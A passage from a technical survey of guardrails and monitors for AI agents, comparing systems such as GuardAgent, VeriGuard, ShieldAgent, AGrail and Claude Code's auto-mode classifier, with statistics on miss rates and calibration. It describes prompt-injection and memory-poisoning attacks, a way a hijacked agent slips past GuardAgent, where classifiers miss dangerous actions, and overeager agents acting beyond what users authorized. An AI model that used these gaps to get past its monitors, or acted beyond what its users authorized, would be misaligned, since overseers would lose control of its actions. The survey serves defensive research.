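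GuardAgent was also slow. Each sample took about 60 seconds and 14 calls to GPT-4o, while the single prompt took 6 to 7 seconds and one call. AgentSpec's fixed rules took a few milliseconds. Xiang and colleagues had found that GuardAgent took roughly as long as the target agent. A minute's delay may be acceptable before a bank transfer, but not before every click on a website.

Chen and colleagues also had GuardAgent check a web agent's actions and send the agent feedback as it worked. They measured the share of its completed tasks that complied with the policies. On GitLab, a platform for software projects, compliance rose from 22.8 to 36.1 percent, and on the map site from 67.9 to 74.3 percent. Even in the best environment, about a quarter of the completed tasks still broke a policy. Some of these violations may be due to how the agent responded to the feedback, since the test did not measure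 GuardAgent's verdicts alone.

### An attacker who targets the guard

The attacks in these tests targeted the web agent, not GuardAgent. The original paper had no attacker, only users who asked for things the rules did not allow them. An attacker could try to interfere with GuardAgent through the target agent's log, which may quote a web page or an email. A prompt injection in that text could influence the model that writes the checking program. An attacker could also target the memory that GuardAgent takes examples from, as Chen and colleagues did with the web agent's memory.

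The checking code may also be vulnerable. CheckRules builds part of each comparison from text the model supplies and runs it with Python's "eval" function, which executes text as code. An attacker who controlled that text might be able to run commands on the machine that hosts the guard, which would violate Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the check.

One of the hand-written examples for Mind2Web-SC shows how a hijacked agent could get past GuardAgent without any of this. A user from outside the permitted countries asks for a list of neighborhood maps of Brooklyn, but the log shows that the agent is about to click "Play" on a song. The example's plan selects the rule based on the user's task. It puts "neighborhood maps" under "Other", so the program grants the action. The benchmark's rules tell the model to select rules this way, which works as long as the agent does what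 the user asked. If a web page had tricked the agent into playing the song, a guard that followed this example would approve the click.

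## Guard models since GuardAgent

GuardAgent's language model writes the checking code while the target agent waits. Two later guards, VeriGuard and ShieldAgent, use a language model before deployment to turn written policies into code or logical rules. AGrail uses one to revise its list of checks as new tasks arrive. Specially trained guard models and the judges in Google's and Anthropic's products give a verdict on each action directly, without writing checking code.

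### VeriGuard: proving the checking code in advance

Suppose a company doesn't allow its agent to email anyone outside the company. VeriGuard's language model reads this rule and a description of the agent. It then writes a Python function that allows or denies an action, a list of the facts the function needs (here, the recipients) and a set of constraints that the function must satisfy. Miculicich and colleagues refine this first draft in three stages:

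1. A model looks for ambiguities, such as whether a contractor's address counts as internal, and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible reading.
2. A model writes test cases, and VeriGuard revises the function when it fails them.
3. Nagini, a program that verifies Python code, tries to prove that the function satisfies its constraints.

The statement that Nagini tries to prove has the form

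{*before*} *p* {*after*}

It means that if the conditions in *before* hold when the function *p* starts, *p* will finish and the conditions in *after* will then hold. For the email rule, *after* could be "if any recipient is outside the company, the answer is deny". If the proof fails, Nagini returns a counterexample, and the model revises the function or the constraints. The loop ends when the proof succeeds or after a fixed number of attempts.

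Once the agent is running, a language model extracts the recipients from the agent's input and output, which the function uses to determine whether to approve the email. If the model misses an address in the CC line, the function will approve the email, and the proof will still be valid. The proof also can't show that the constraints express what the user meant. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that users have to check this themselves.

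They tested VeriGuard on ASB, a benchmark of attacks on agents that includes prompt injection and poisoned memories. Without a defense, between 50 and 64 percent of attacks succeeded on average, depending on the agent's model. VeriGuard stopped all of them. But so did a much simpler guard, a language model that received the same information and judged directly whether an action complied with the policy. The two differed in how many of their original tasks the agents still completed:

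| Agent's model | No attack, no guard | Under attack, direct judge | Under attack, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.5% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.8% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

This advantage may have little to do with the proofs. In these runs, VeriGuard blocked the suspicious tool call, identified the violated policy to the agent and prompted it to make a new plan. When VeriGuard only blocked the call, the agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 44.6 percent of its tasks, not much more than with the direct judge. The researchers added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, and attack success reached zero before they added the proof. The benchmark therefore can't show whether proofs catch violations that ordinary tests would miss.

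On the web tasks of Mind2Web-SC, VeriGuard's scores with GPT-4o imply about nine false blocks and one miss in 200 examples. GuardAgent's errors with GPT-4 on the same tasks had all been misses.

### ShieldAgent: rules with weights

VeriGuard starts from a short request, but many real policies are in long documents such as a company handbook or the EU's AI Act. ShieldAgent, by Chen and colleagues, uses GPT-4o to extract individual policies from such documents and translate them into linear temporal logic, the language that Java PathExplorer used. Each rule about an action refers to yes-or-no facts, such as whether the user has confirmed a deletion. GPT-4o then splits vague rules into more specific ones and merges duplicates, and human experts can correct the result. Finally, ShieldAgent groups the rules by action into "probabilistic rule circuits", so that a proposed deletion triggers only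 the rules relevant to deletions.

The circuits are probabilistic because some of the extracted rules will be wrong, and enforcing all of them strictly would cause many false blocks. Each rule therefore has a weight, which ShieldAgent learns from labeled or simulated runs. When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent establishes the relevant facts and compares two possible worlds, one in which the agent takes the action and one in which it doesn't. The probability of each world is proportional to

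exp(sum of the weights of the rules that hold in it)

ShieldAgent allows the action if

*P*(action) − *P*(no action) ≥ ε

where ε is a threshold that the operator sets. Suppose there are two rules about deleting data, "only after the user confirms" with weight 2 and "only during office hours" with weight 1. If the agent deletes nothing, both rules hold and the sum is 3. If it does delete something, the result depends on the circumstances:

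| Proposed deletion | Sum of weights | *P*(action) | *P*(action) − *P*(no action) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed, during office hours | 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Confirmed, at night | 2 | 0.27 | −0.46 |
| Not confirmed, during office hours | 1 | 0.12 | −0.76 |

With ε = −0.5, ShieldAgent blocks the unconfirmed deletion but allows the one at night, even though that deletion breaks a rule. With ε = −0.4, it blocks both. ShieldAgent is therefore not sound in the formal sense, even if it gets every fact right. An operator who needs a rule to hold without exception would have to enforce it separately.

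On ShieldAgent-Bench, ShieldAgent judged 90.4 percent of runs correctly after attacks on the web agent's memory and 91.7 percent after attacks through web pages. It wrongly flagged 5.6 and 4.0 percent of safe runs, less than half GuardAgent's rates. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o check every rule separately and flag a run if it found any violation. This method wrongly flagged 18.1 and 15.0 percent of safe runs, probably because a small chance of error on each rule adds up over a long list.

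The researchers designed their attacks to violate policies they had already extracted, so the test doesn't measure how often extraction misses a rule in the original document. ShieldAgent also helped less when it gave feedback to a working agent. On GitLab, only 50.7 percent of completed tasks complied with the policies, though this was more than with GuardAgent.

### RoboGuard: rules that depend on what is in the room

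*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, a guardrail for robots that take their plans from a language model. A robot's designer can write "do not harm people" in advance but can't list the places the robot must avoid, because people move around. RoboGuard therefore translates its general rules into temporal logic while the robot is operating.

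The robot keeps a map of the regions it can reach and the objects and people in them. A second language model reads this map and the rules, reasons through each rule and writes formulas about the robot's possible actions. For example, if a person is in region 2 and the user wants the robot to run into them, the model might write □¬goto(region 2), which means the robot must never go there. An automaton built from these formulas then checks the proposed plan. If the plan violates a formula, RoboGuard replaces the plan with one that complies, much as a shield replaces an unsafe output.

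The model that writes the formulas never receives the user's request. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, can therefore corrupt the plan but has no direct way to influence the rules. Ravichandran and colleagues tested this with seven harmful behaviors, including blocking an emergency exit and searching for a weapon, in simulated versions of real buildings and grounds. When attacked with RoboPAIR, an automated jailbreaking method, the unguarded planner produced a harmful plan in 92.3 percent of attempts, which RoboGuard reduced to 2.3 percent. Attackers who could see the guard's internal state and adapt their prompts to it succeeded in 5.2 percent of attempts. On a physical robot, every RoboPAIR attack succeeded against the unguarded planner, while RoboGuard stopped all of them.

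RoboGuard didn't interfere with any of the ten safe tasks in its test, but a test that small could easily have missed a false-block rate of 10 percent.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas, so the remaining failures came from missing or incorrect formulas. In some experiments, for example, the model had to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon. When the researchers had it write the formulas without reasoning through the rules first, attack success in the office building rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent. The guarantee also depends on the map, so the formulas can't protect a person the robot's sensors miss.

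### AGrail: a list of checks that changes with use

An office agent can also cause harm that depends on its surroundings. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a user asks an agent to move a file to another folder. The command is harmless unless that folder already contains a file with the same name, which the agent would overwrite. Their guard, AGrail, starts from three general criteria, which are to keep information intact, confidential and available. It works out specific checks for each kind of action and improves them over time:

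1. A small model describes the proposed action in general terms, and AGrail retrieves the checks it has stored for similar actions.
2. A language model called the Analyzer revises these checks, merges duplicates and adds new ones, such as "is there already a file with this name?"
3. A second copy of the same model, the Executor, deletes checks that it considers redundant or wrong. It carries out the others, either by reasoning or by using a tool, for instance one that inspects the folder.
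4. AGrail blocks the action if the Executor finds it unsafe, and stores the revised list of checks for next time.

Luo and colleagues built a benchmark, Safe-OS, in which agents operate a real Linux system. They compared AGrail with a simple prompt that asked the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a verdict:

| Safe-OS | AGrail | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions allowed | 95.6% | 50.0% |
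| Successful prompt injections | 0% | 14.3% |
| Successful sabotage, such as damaging files | 3.8% | 0% |
| Harm that depends on the surroundings | 5% | 20% |

The simple prompt was best at stopping sabotage, but it blocked half of the harmless actions. AGrail was less effective against hidden elements in web pages that trick an agent into leaking its user's data. It missed 6 percent of these attacks in one version of the test and 28 percent in another.

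The stored checks helped weaker models most. On Mind2Web-SC, AGrail's accuracy with GPT-4o-mini was 67.9 percent without memory and 84.1 percent when it could keep updating its checks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it rose from 95.6 to 99.1 percent. Changing the order of the tasks also shifted GPT-4o-mini's results by about 8 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for Claude.

AGrail gets no feedback on whether its verdicts were right. If the Executor deletes a good check because it seems to block legitimate work, AGrail may repeat the mistake on later tasks until the Analyzer happens to add the check again. A company could limit this risk by letting the list change during a trial period and then freezing it. In the same tests, frozen lists scored 70.9 percent with GPT-4o-mini and 96.5 percent with Claude, so freezing them lost most of the benefit.

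### Models trained to judge tool calls

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, argue that ShieldAgent and AGrail are too slow to check every tool call. They trained a model, TS-Guard, to do this in a single pass. It reads the user's request, the run so far and the proposed call, along with the descriptions of the tools where these are available. After a short analysis, it answers three questions:

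- Is the user's request harmful?
- Is the proposed call connected to an attack, such as an instruction planted in a web page?
- Is the call safe, unsafe or somewhere in between?

Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard by reinforcement learning on 2,193 labeled steps from agents' runs. The reward for each step starts at 1 and falls by a third for each wrong answer, so the full reward requires identifying the cause of a danger as well as giving the right verdict.

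They tested it on steps from three other sets of runs and compared it with several models, including GPT-4o. The rates below are calculated from the accuracy and recall they report. In this version of the test, steps labeled "in between" count as unsafe.

| Source of the steps | TS-Guard: misses | TS-Guard: false blocks | GPT-4o: misses | GPT-4o: false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harmful requests | 3% | 46% | 4% | 78% |
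| ASB, various attacks | 6% | 4% | 40% | 29% |
| AgentDojo, prompt injections | 11% | 7% | 0% | 62% |

GPT-4o caught every unsafe step on AgentDojo, but it also flagged most of the safe ones, which would make it useless as a gate. TS-Guard was much more balanced there, but on AgentHarm it flagged nearly half of the safe steps. Its overall accuracy on AgentHarm was still 84.8 percent because most of the steps in that test were unsafe. TS-Guard did best on ASB, which may be partly because its training data included runs from other parts of that benchmark.

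*AgentDoG* (2026) presents a family of guard models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, small enough for many companies to run themselves. They are meant to identify unsafe actions and their causes, and to point out actions that look safe but make no sense for the task. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a successor that evaluates an agent's entire run. This helps with harm that builds up over several steps, but a verdict on a finished run comes too late to block anything. To block actions with such a model, an operator would have to give it the unfinished run before each new call.

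### Google's two checks

In November 2026, Google was offering a preview of a judge for companies' agents, under the name semantic governance policies. A company writes rules in plain English, such as that the agent may not automatically process refunds above $75. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* explains that nothing translates these rules into code or logic. A language model reads them and applies two checks to each tool call that the agent's model proposes:

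- Does the call comply with the company's rules?
- Does it match what the user asked for?

The call has to pass both checks, although a company can turn off the second. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example, an agent that helps a finance team with its files and email. Its only rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to addresses at the company's own domain, no matter how urgent the request is or how senior the person making it.

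| Proposed call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email the results to the company's controller | Allow | The address is internal |
| Email them to an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail account | Deny | The company's rule forbids it |
| Delete the drafts in a folder, as hidden text in a planning document instructs | Deny | The user didn't ask for it, and no policy allows it |

Ordinary code could check the addresses, but the judge is needed to determine whether an email contains unreleased results. It is also needed to identify the deletion as unrelated to the user's request, although no rule mentions deletions.

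A gateway between the agent and its model intercepts the model's response and, if the judge denies the call, replaces the call with a message that explains why. The agent's software never receives the denied call, so it can't run it. The agent can also use the explanation to tell the user what happened.

Google warns that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model. The same email could pass one day and fail the next. Google therefore recommends starting with a dry run, in which a company reviews the judge's verdicts before letting them block anything. The log also contains the judge's reasons, so the company can see whether a bad verdict came from an unclear rule or a missing fact. The finance rule, for example, depends on the date of the earnings release. Google advises putting such facts in the agent's instructions, where the judge can read them.

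The judge doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it generates them, so Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* requires agents to call their models without streaming. If a developer turns streaming on to make an agent feel faster, the gate no longer meets Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the check.

### The classifier in Claude Code

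Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93 percent of these requests, and over time many stopped reading them closely. In auto mode, a classifier based on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 decides instead. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that auto mode is now the default.

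Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows read-only tools, such as text search, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and undo. The classifier checks the rest, including terminal commands and web requests, in two stages. The first stage outputs only yes or no and is biased toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage processes the same material and reasons about it before deciding.

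The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes the results because they may contain prompt injections. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to a website and the agent tries to follow it, the classifier sees the attempt but not the file, and the user's messages contain no such request. A separate detector scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

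Without the agent's explanations and the results of its actions, the classifier can't tell whether an agent trying to cancel "job abc123" found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation, and found that including the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching an overeager agent, one that tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized.

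Anthropic measured both kinds of error:

| | False blocks in 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents | Misses in 52 real overeager actions | Misses in 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every rewording made the classifier worse overall.

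With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In the tests of Tether, auto mode on its own missed fewer than a tenth of the adversarial runs. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81 percent of the dangerous actions in a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in managing software systems. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks. Such an edit may be easy to undo in a program's source code but do immediate damage in a file that controls a running system.

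Anthropic doesn't present auto mode as a substitute for careful human review of important systems. It is an improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent without checks, but probably worse for those who actually read every request.

### Inspection, unforeseen cases and delay

VeriGuard gives people the most to inspect before an agent starts work, since they can read the function, its constraints and the list of facts it needs. ShieldAgent's rules are readable too, but a reviewer has to work out how their weights affect the result. A reviewer can read AGrail's stored checks at any time, but they may change from one day to the next. Google's and Anthropic's rules are the easiest to read because they are in plain English, but nobody can tell from the text how the judge will apply them to a particular call. TS-Guard has no list of rules, but its developers can test it, and its short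 analyses may help explain individual verdicts afterwards.

The order is roughly reversed for dangers that nobody foresaw. If a company's policy covers only email, VeriGuard's function probably won't stop the agent from deleting a folder. AGrail might write a new check for the deletion, and Google's and Anthropic's judges can block the deletion because the user didn't ask for it. But comparing actions with the user's request doesn't help when the request itself is the problem. If an employee asks an agent to delete the wrong folder, the deletion will probably pass the intent check, and only a rule about deletions would stop it.

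A guard can be slow even when its rules are prepared in advance. ShieldAgent took 31 to 34 seconds per sample and made around ten calls to GPT-4o, because it still had to establish the facts for each rule. This was about half of GuardAgent's time but five times as long as a single prompt with the whole policy. VeriGuard needs a language model to extract the facts before its function can run, and Miculicich and colleagues don't report how long this takes. RoboGuard uses one model call for each plan, and AGrail uses at least two for each action, plus any tools. TS-Guard needs only one pass. Claude Code saves the most time by not consulting a model about routine actions and by asking for a one-word answer about most of the others. However, any action that skips the classifier has to be harmless for some other reason, as the edits to project files showed.

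## Missed violations and false blocks

A gate's miss rate is the share of violating actions that it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of compliant actions that it blocks. Every gate whose judge makes mistakes involves a trade-off between the two. Claude Code's two-stage classifier, for example, avoids most false blocks but lets more violations through as a result.

Many judges return a score, and the gate blocks every action whose score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless actions. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured this for a guard that checks people's requests to a chatbot. The researchers set the threshold so that the guard flagged a fixed share of ordinary conversations, then counted how many of 105 harmful requests it caught:

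| Ordinary conversations flagged | Harmful requests caught, original guard | Harmful requests caught, fine-tuned guard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 47% |
| 1% | 24% | 89% |
| 2% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 62% | 96% |
| 10% | 68% | 98% |

The fine-tuned guard is better at every threshold in the table. But at the threshold where it flags 1 percent of ordinary conversations, it also flags 9.4 percent of the requests in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A false-block rate therefore applies only to the kind of harmless material in the test. An agent that often deletes files for good reasons will probably have a higher false-block rate than one measured on routine email.

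Statisticians call a graph of these pairs of rates an ROC curve. They often summarize it by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant action. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1. The AUC covers all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. Ray found three judges with AUCs of about 0.81 whose curves were quite different at low false-block rates. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites similar evidence from four agent benchmarks, where good ranking did not guarantee useful alerts at low false-alarm rates.

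The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common violations are. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue agents, a language-model judge caught 95.4 percent of violations and wrongly flagged 5.6 percent of harmless cases. Since 8.1 percent of the test cases were violations, about 60 percent of its alarms were correct. If only 1 percent had been violations, the same judge would catch 95 of the 100 violations in 10,000 cases and raise 554 false alarms, so about 15 percent of its alarms would be correct.

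### The best curve for the available information

Suppose a judge gives one of three scores, and a company knows how often each occurs:

| Score | Share of violations | Share of compliant actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| Medium | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| Low | 10% | 80% | 0.125 |

The best rule blocks actions whose scores have the highest ratio first. Blocking only high-scoring actions gives a miss rate of 40 percent and a false-block rate of 5 percent. Blocking medium-scoring actions as well lowers the miss rate to 10 percent but raises the false-block rate to 20 percent. Blocking all high-scoring actions and a random half of the medium-scoring ones gives a miss rate of 25 percent and a false-block rate of 12.5 percent. Other rules do worse. For example, blocking all medium-scoring actions and half of the high-scoring ones has the same 40 percent miss rate as blocking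 only high-scoring actions, but its false-block rate is 17.5 percent rather than 5.

Ray applies the 1933 Neyman–Pearson lemma to gates. For any fixed information about a proposed action, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate, and no wrapper or ensemble that uses the same information can go below it. The result covers a single decision and assumes that the gate's verdicts don't influence what the agent proposes.

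An ensemble can still outperform its members, because no single judge is likely to make the best use of the text it reads. In one of Ray's comparisons, averaging three judges' scores gave an AUC of 0.839, while the best single judge reached 0.814. The benefit depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose a gate blocks an action when either of two judges flags it, and each judge misses 10 percent of violations and flags 5 percent of compliant actions. The combined miss rate can be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent, and the false-block rate from 5 to 10 percent.

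New information can raise the limit on a judge's accuracy. *trajectory-judge* (2026) found that a judge given only the user's request and the agent's reply missed faults that the same model could find when told to check each step. Ray tested whether judges can use information about who gave an instruction. He presented 123 tool calls from AgentDojo twice, once with the instruction coming from the user and once with it coming from a tool's output, which made the call unauthorized. The two calls were identical, so a judge that read only the call could do no better than chance, or 50 percent. Given the context, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorized version as riskier 96.7 percent of the time, counting ties as half. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 56.1 percent, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 50 percent, no better than chance.

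### How errors add up over a task

A gate on an agent makes many decisions per task. Let *q* be the probability that a step is a violation and *b* the miss rate. The probability that a given step is a violation and gets through is *qb*. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one miss in *H* steps is

1 − (1 − *qb*)^*H*

With a miss rate of 5 percent, this gives:

| Steps in the task | Share of steps that are violations | Chance of at least one miss |
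|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 64% |
| 20 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 2% | 2% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% |

The first row might describe a hijacked agent that tries to break a rule at every step, and the third might describe an ordinary agent that occasionally makes a mistake. The judge would need a miss rate of about 0.26 percent to keep the hijacked agent's chance of success at 5 percent over 20 steps.

False blocks add up in the same way. A gate that blocks 5 percent of compliant calls will interrupt 64 percent of harmless 20-step tasks at least once. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a trained guard on VIOLA, a collection of recorded runs by teams of agents, where each run has about 15 calls. The guard blocked at least one call in 12 of the 18 harmless runs. If its errors were independent, a false-block rate of only about 7 percent per call would explain this. With only 18 runs,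 the true share of interrupted runs could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 87 percent.

The risk per task can also be high when the average risk per step is low. *G-CARB* (2026) proves this with an example in which every run has 100 actions and the last action does serious damage in 30 percent of runs. If a gate allows every action, at most 1 percent of the actions in any run are harmful, but 30 percent of the runs end in serious damage.

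### When errors are not independent

A judge's misses may cluster in certain tasks. If it misses all 20 violations in 5 percent of the hijacked agent's tasks and catches every violation in the rest, its miss rate is still 5 percent, but the chance of at least one miss in a task is 5 percent, rather than the 64 percent it would be if misses were independent. If each task instead contained exactly one miss, the miss rate would be the same, but every task would fail. However the misses are distributed, the chance can't exceed *H* × *q* × *b*, which is 2 percent for the ordinary agent with 20 steps.

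Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, measured such dependence in a system that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. The correlation between errors at the two stages ranged from about zero to 0.78, depending on the task. Errors were still correlated when the two stages used different models, because some inputs were hard for both. In a chain of decisions, this correlation lowers the chance that at least one goes wrong. But it makes a second judge less useful as a backup, since both judges will tend to miss the same violations.

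The agent can also create dependence. If a gate blocks a call and the agent tries again in different words, its later proposals depend on the gate's earlier verdicts, so the formula no longer applies.

### Setting the threshold from labeled violations

A company usually doesn't know its judge's true ROC curve, but it can collect examples. Conformal calibration uses them to choose a threshold that keeps the expected miss rate at or below a target *t*. In Ray's version, the company gathers *n* actions that it knows to be violations, has the judge score them, and sorts the scores. The threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where

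*k* = (*n* + 1) × *t*, rounded down

With 99 violations and a target of 5 percent, *k* is 5, so the gate blocks everything that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest violation. A new violation gets through only if it scores lower than that, which puts it among the lowest five of the 100. If it comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 5 percent chance of getting through.

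The method needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed or whether the judge is any good. With too few examples, however, *k* becomes zero:

| Labeled violations | *k* for a 5% target | *k* for a 10% target |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | 1 |
| 19 | 1 | 2 |
| 99 | 5 | 10 |

When *k* is zero, no observed score is low enough to meet the target, so the gate has to block every action. This meets the target because no violations get through, but it makes the agent useless.

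Long tasks require more labeled violations when risk is controlled at each step. To keep the risk over 20 steps at 5 percent, Ray's certificate divides the target by 20, which leaves 0.25 percent per step and requires at least 399 labeled violations. Calibrating on whole runs instead, using the lowest score among each run's violations, requires only 19 runs for the same 5 percent target. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) also treats the whole run as the unit, which allows the steps within a run to depend on each other in any way.

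The standard guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a company might have collected. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a stronger guarantee that holds for, say, 95 percent of calibration sets. With the threshold at the lowest score, the stronger guarantee requires 59 violations for 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most 5 percent, while the average guarantee requires 19.

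Calibrating a monitor also can't improve the judge it relies on. Schirmer and colleagues calibrated monitors to limit false alarms and then counted how many harmful outputs the monitors caught. Monitors with a judge trained for the task caught nearly all of them. On conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers, monitors that relied on Llama Guard caught less than 80 percent.

### What calibration assumes

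All these guarantees require exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new cases would be equally likely in any order. In practice, the violations the gate faces must resemble those in the calibration set. Opoku and Banahene consider this assumption often too strong for real agents, because documents, tools and users' questions change. Li tested calibrated classifiers on network traffic from a different source. Each classifier produced a set of possible labels that was supposed to include the right one most of the time. In all 12 tests, the set never included the right label, even though the classifiers' single best guess was right up to 78 percent of the time.

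A low overall violation rate can also hide failures when most cases are harmless. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) examined the fields of tool calls separately, because outside text may reasonably influence the body of an email but not the recipient. In a test with prompt injections, they calibrated a single threshold to allow at most 10 percent violations across all fields. The many harmless fields kept the overall rate at 2.9 percent, but the threshold missed every attacked field that determined where an action would go, such as a recipient or an account.

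Rahman and colleagues therefore calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of field. With a 1 percent target for recipients and accounts, violations stayed between 0 and 0.3 percent across six models. But the agents scored only 9.4 to 14.9 percent on their measure of utility, even with a detector that had access to the attacker's goal. Each calibration set had at most 22 examples of passwords and other credentials. With so few, the lowest target the researchers could certify averaged at least 6.7 percent for every model, so they had to pool credentials with other fields.

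Misleading text in what a judge reads can raise its miss rate, so a threshold calibrated on ordinary violations no longer guarantees the target. Ray shows that a company that knows the largest increase such text can cause can subtract it from the target for each step before calibrating. For 20 steps and a total risk of 5 percent, the target per step is 0.25 percent. An increase of at most 0.1 percentage points would leave a target of 0.15 percent, but an increase of 0.25 points or more would leave nothing, and the gate would have to block everything. Ray lists finding a reliable upper limit as an open problem, since testing particular texts gives only a lower limit.

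### Ray's test of 23 judges

In July 2026, Ray reported how 23 judges scored 132 instructions from AgentDojo. Of these, 97 were users' tasks and 35 were attackers' goals, which counted as violations. The judges included open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, commercial models and a dedicated guard. Their AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. Larger models were not consistently better, but the test was too small to rank the judges reliably. Reliably detecting a 0.05 difference in AUC between two judges would have taken roughly 270 to 2,000 instructions, depending on the pair.

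Ray repeatedly split the instructions in half, calibrated each judge on one half and tested it on the other. With a target miss rate of 5 percent, every judge had to block everything regardless of its quality, because each half contained only 17 or 18 violations and the method needs 19.

For the 10 percent target, the threshold was the lowest score among the violations in the half used for calibration. With that threshold, Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google with an AUC of 0.81, missed 1 percent of violations and falsely blocked 78 percent of users' tasks. At least one attacker's goal must have scored lower than most of the legitimate tasks. Three more violations would have made each half large enough for the 5 percent target, but the threshold would again have been the lowest score, so Gemma would probably have blocked about as many harmless tasks.

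With a target miss rate of 20 percent, Gemma missed 13.8 percent of violations, but the upper limit of the statistical interval was 26.4 percent, so Ray doesn't count it as a success. He tested four targets for each of the 23 judges, 92 combinations in all. In 24 of them the judge blocked everything, in 26 the interval's upper limit met the target, and in the other 42 only the measured miss rate did.

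These results probably understate how well judges would do in a real gate. The judges read bare instructions, with no tool call, earlier steps or indication of who was asking, and some of the attackers' goals are hard to recognize without that context. When Ray used 60 written-out tool calls instead, Qwen2.5-7B missed 6.4 percent of violations and falsely blocked only 3 percent of compliant calls at the 10 percent target. Those calls may have been unusually clear cases, since they came from a small set compiled for the study. Many of the judges were also small or old by late 2026, although the panel included Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

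### Newer judges and complete runs

Shang and colleagues at Amazon tested newer judges on tool calls that an agent had proposed and the researchers had run in a simulated environment. The ten kinds of policy included limits on amounts, forbidden hours and access only to a user's own records. Every violation used a permitted tool, so the guard had to check the details of the call. The table gives results for 1,070 runs, half of which contained a violation. A run counts as missed if at least one violating call goes through before a block.

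| Guard | Violating runs missed | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No separate guard, policy in the agent's prompt (Claude Sonnet 5) | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Phi-4 | 15.0% | 28.4% |
| PolicyGuard-4B, a specialized guard | 32.5% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 8.2% | 7.5% |

These results are much better than Gemma's on bare instructions, but the best guard still missed about one violating run in twelve. The policies were also relatively easy to check, because a single call was always enough to identify a violation. With the right data, ordinary code could enforce a limit on amounts without errors. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their guards with complete rule checks.

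Training made the Qwen3-14B guard stricter, so misses fell and false blocks rose in its two rows, but it also improved the trade-off between these errors. The guard could choose among five responses, from "pass" to "block", and only "block" stopped a call. Before training, it gave nearly 97 percent of violating calls a response of "verify" or stricter, but often did not block them. Shang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with "verify" also counting as a block, and the trained guard then had fewer misses and fewer false blocks than the untrained one.

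A judge's score on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its score on another. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, tested GPT-5.4 as a judge of single steps and whole runs. It classified 93.9 percent of steps from AgentDojo correctly but only 68.8 percent of steps from AgentHarm. For whole runs, its accuracy was 91.8 percent on R-Judge and 65.9 percent on ATBench.

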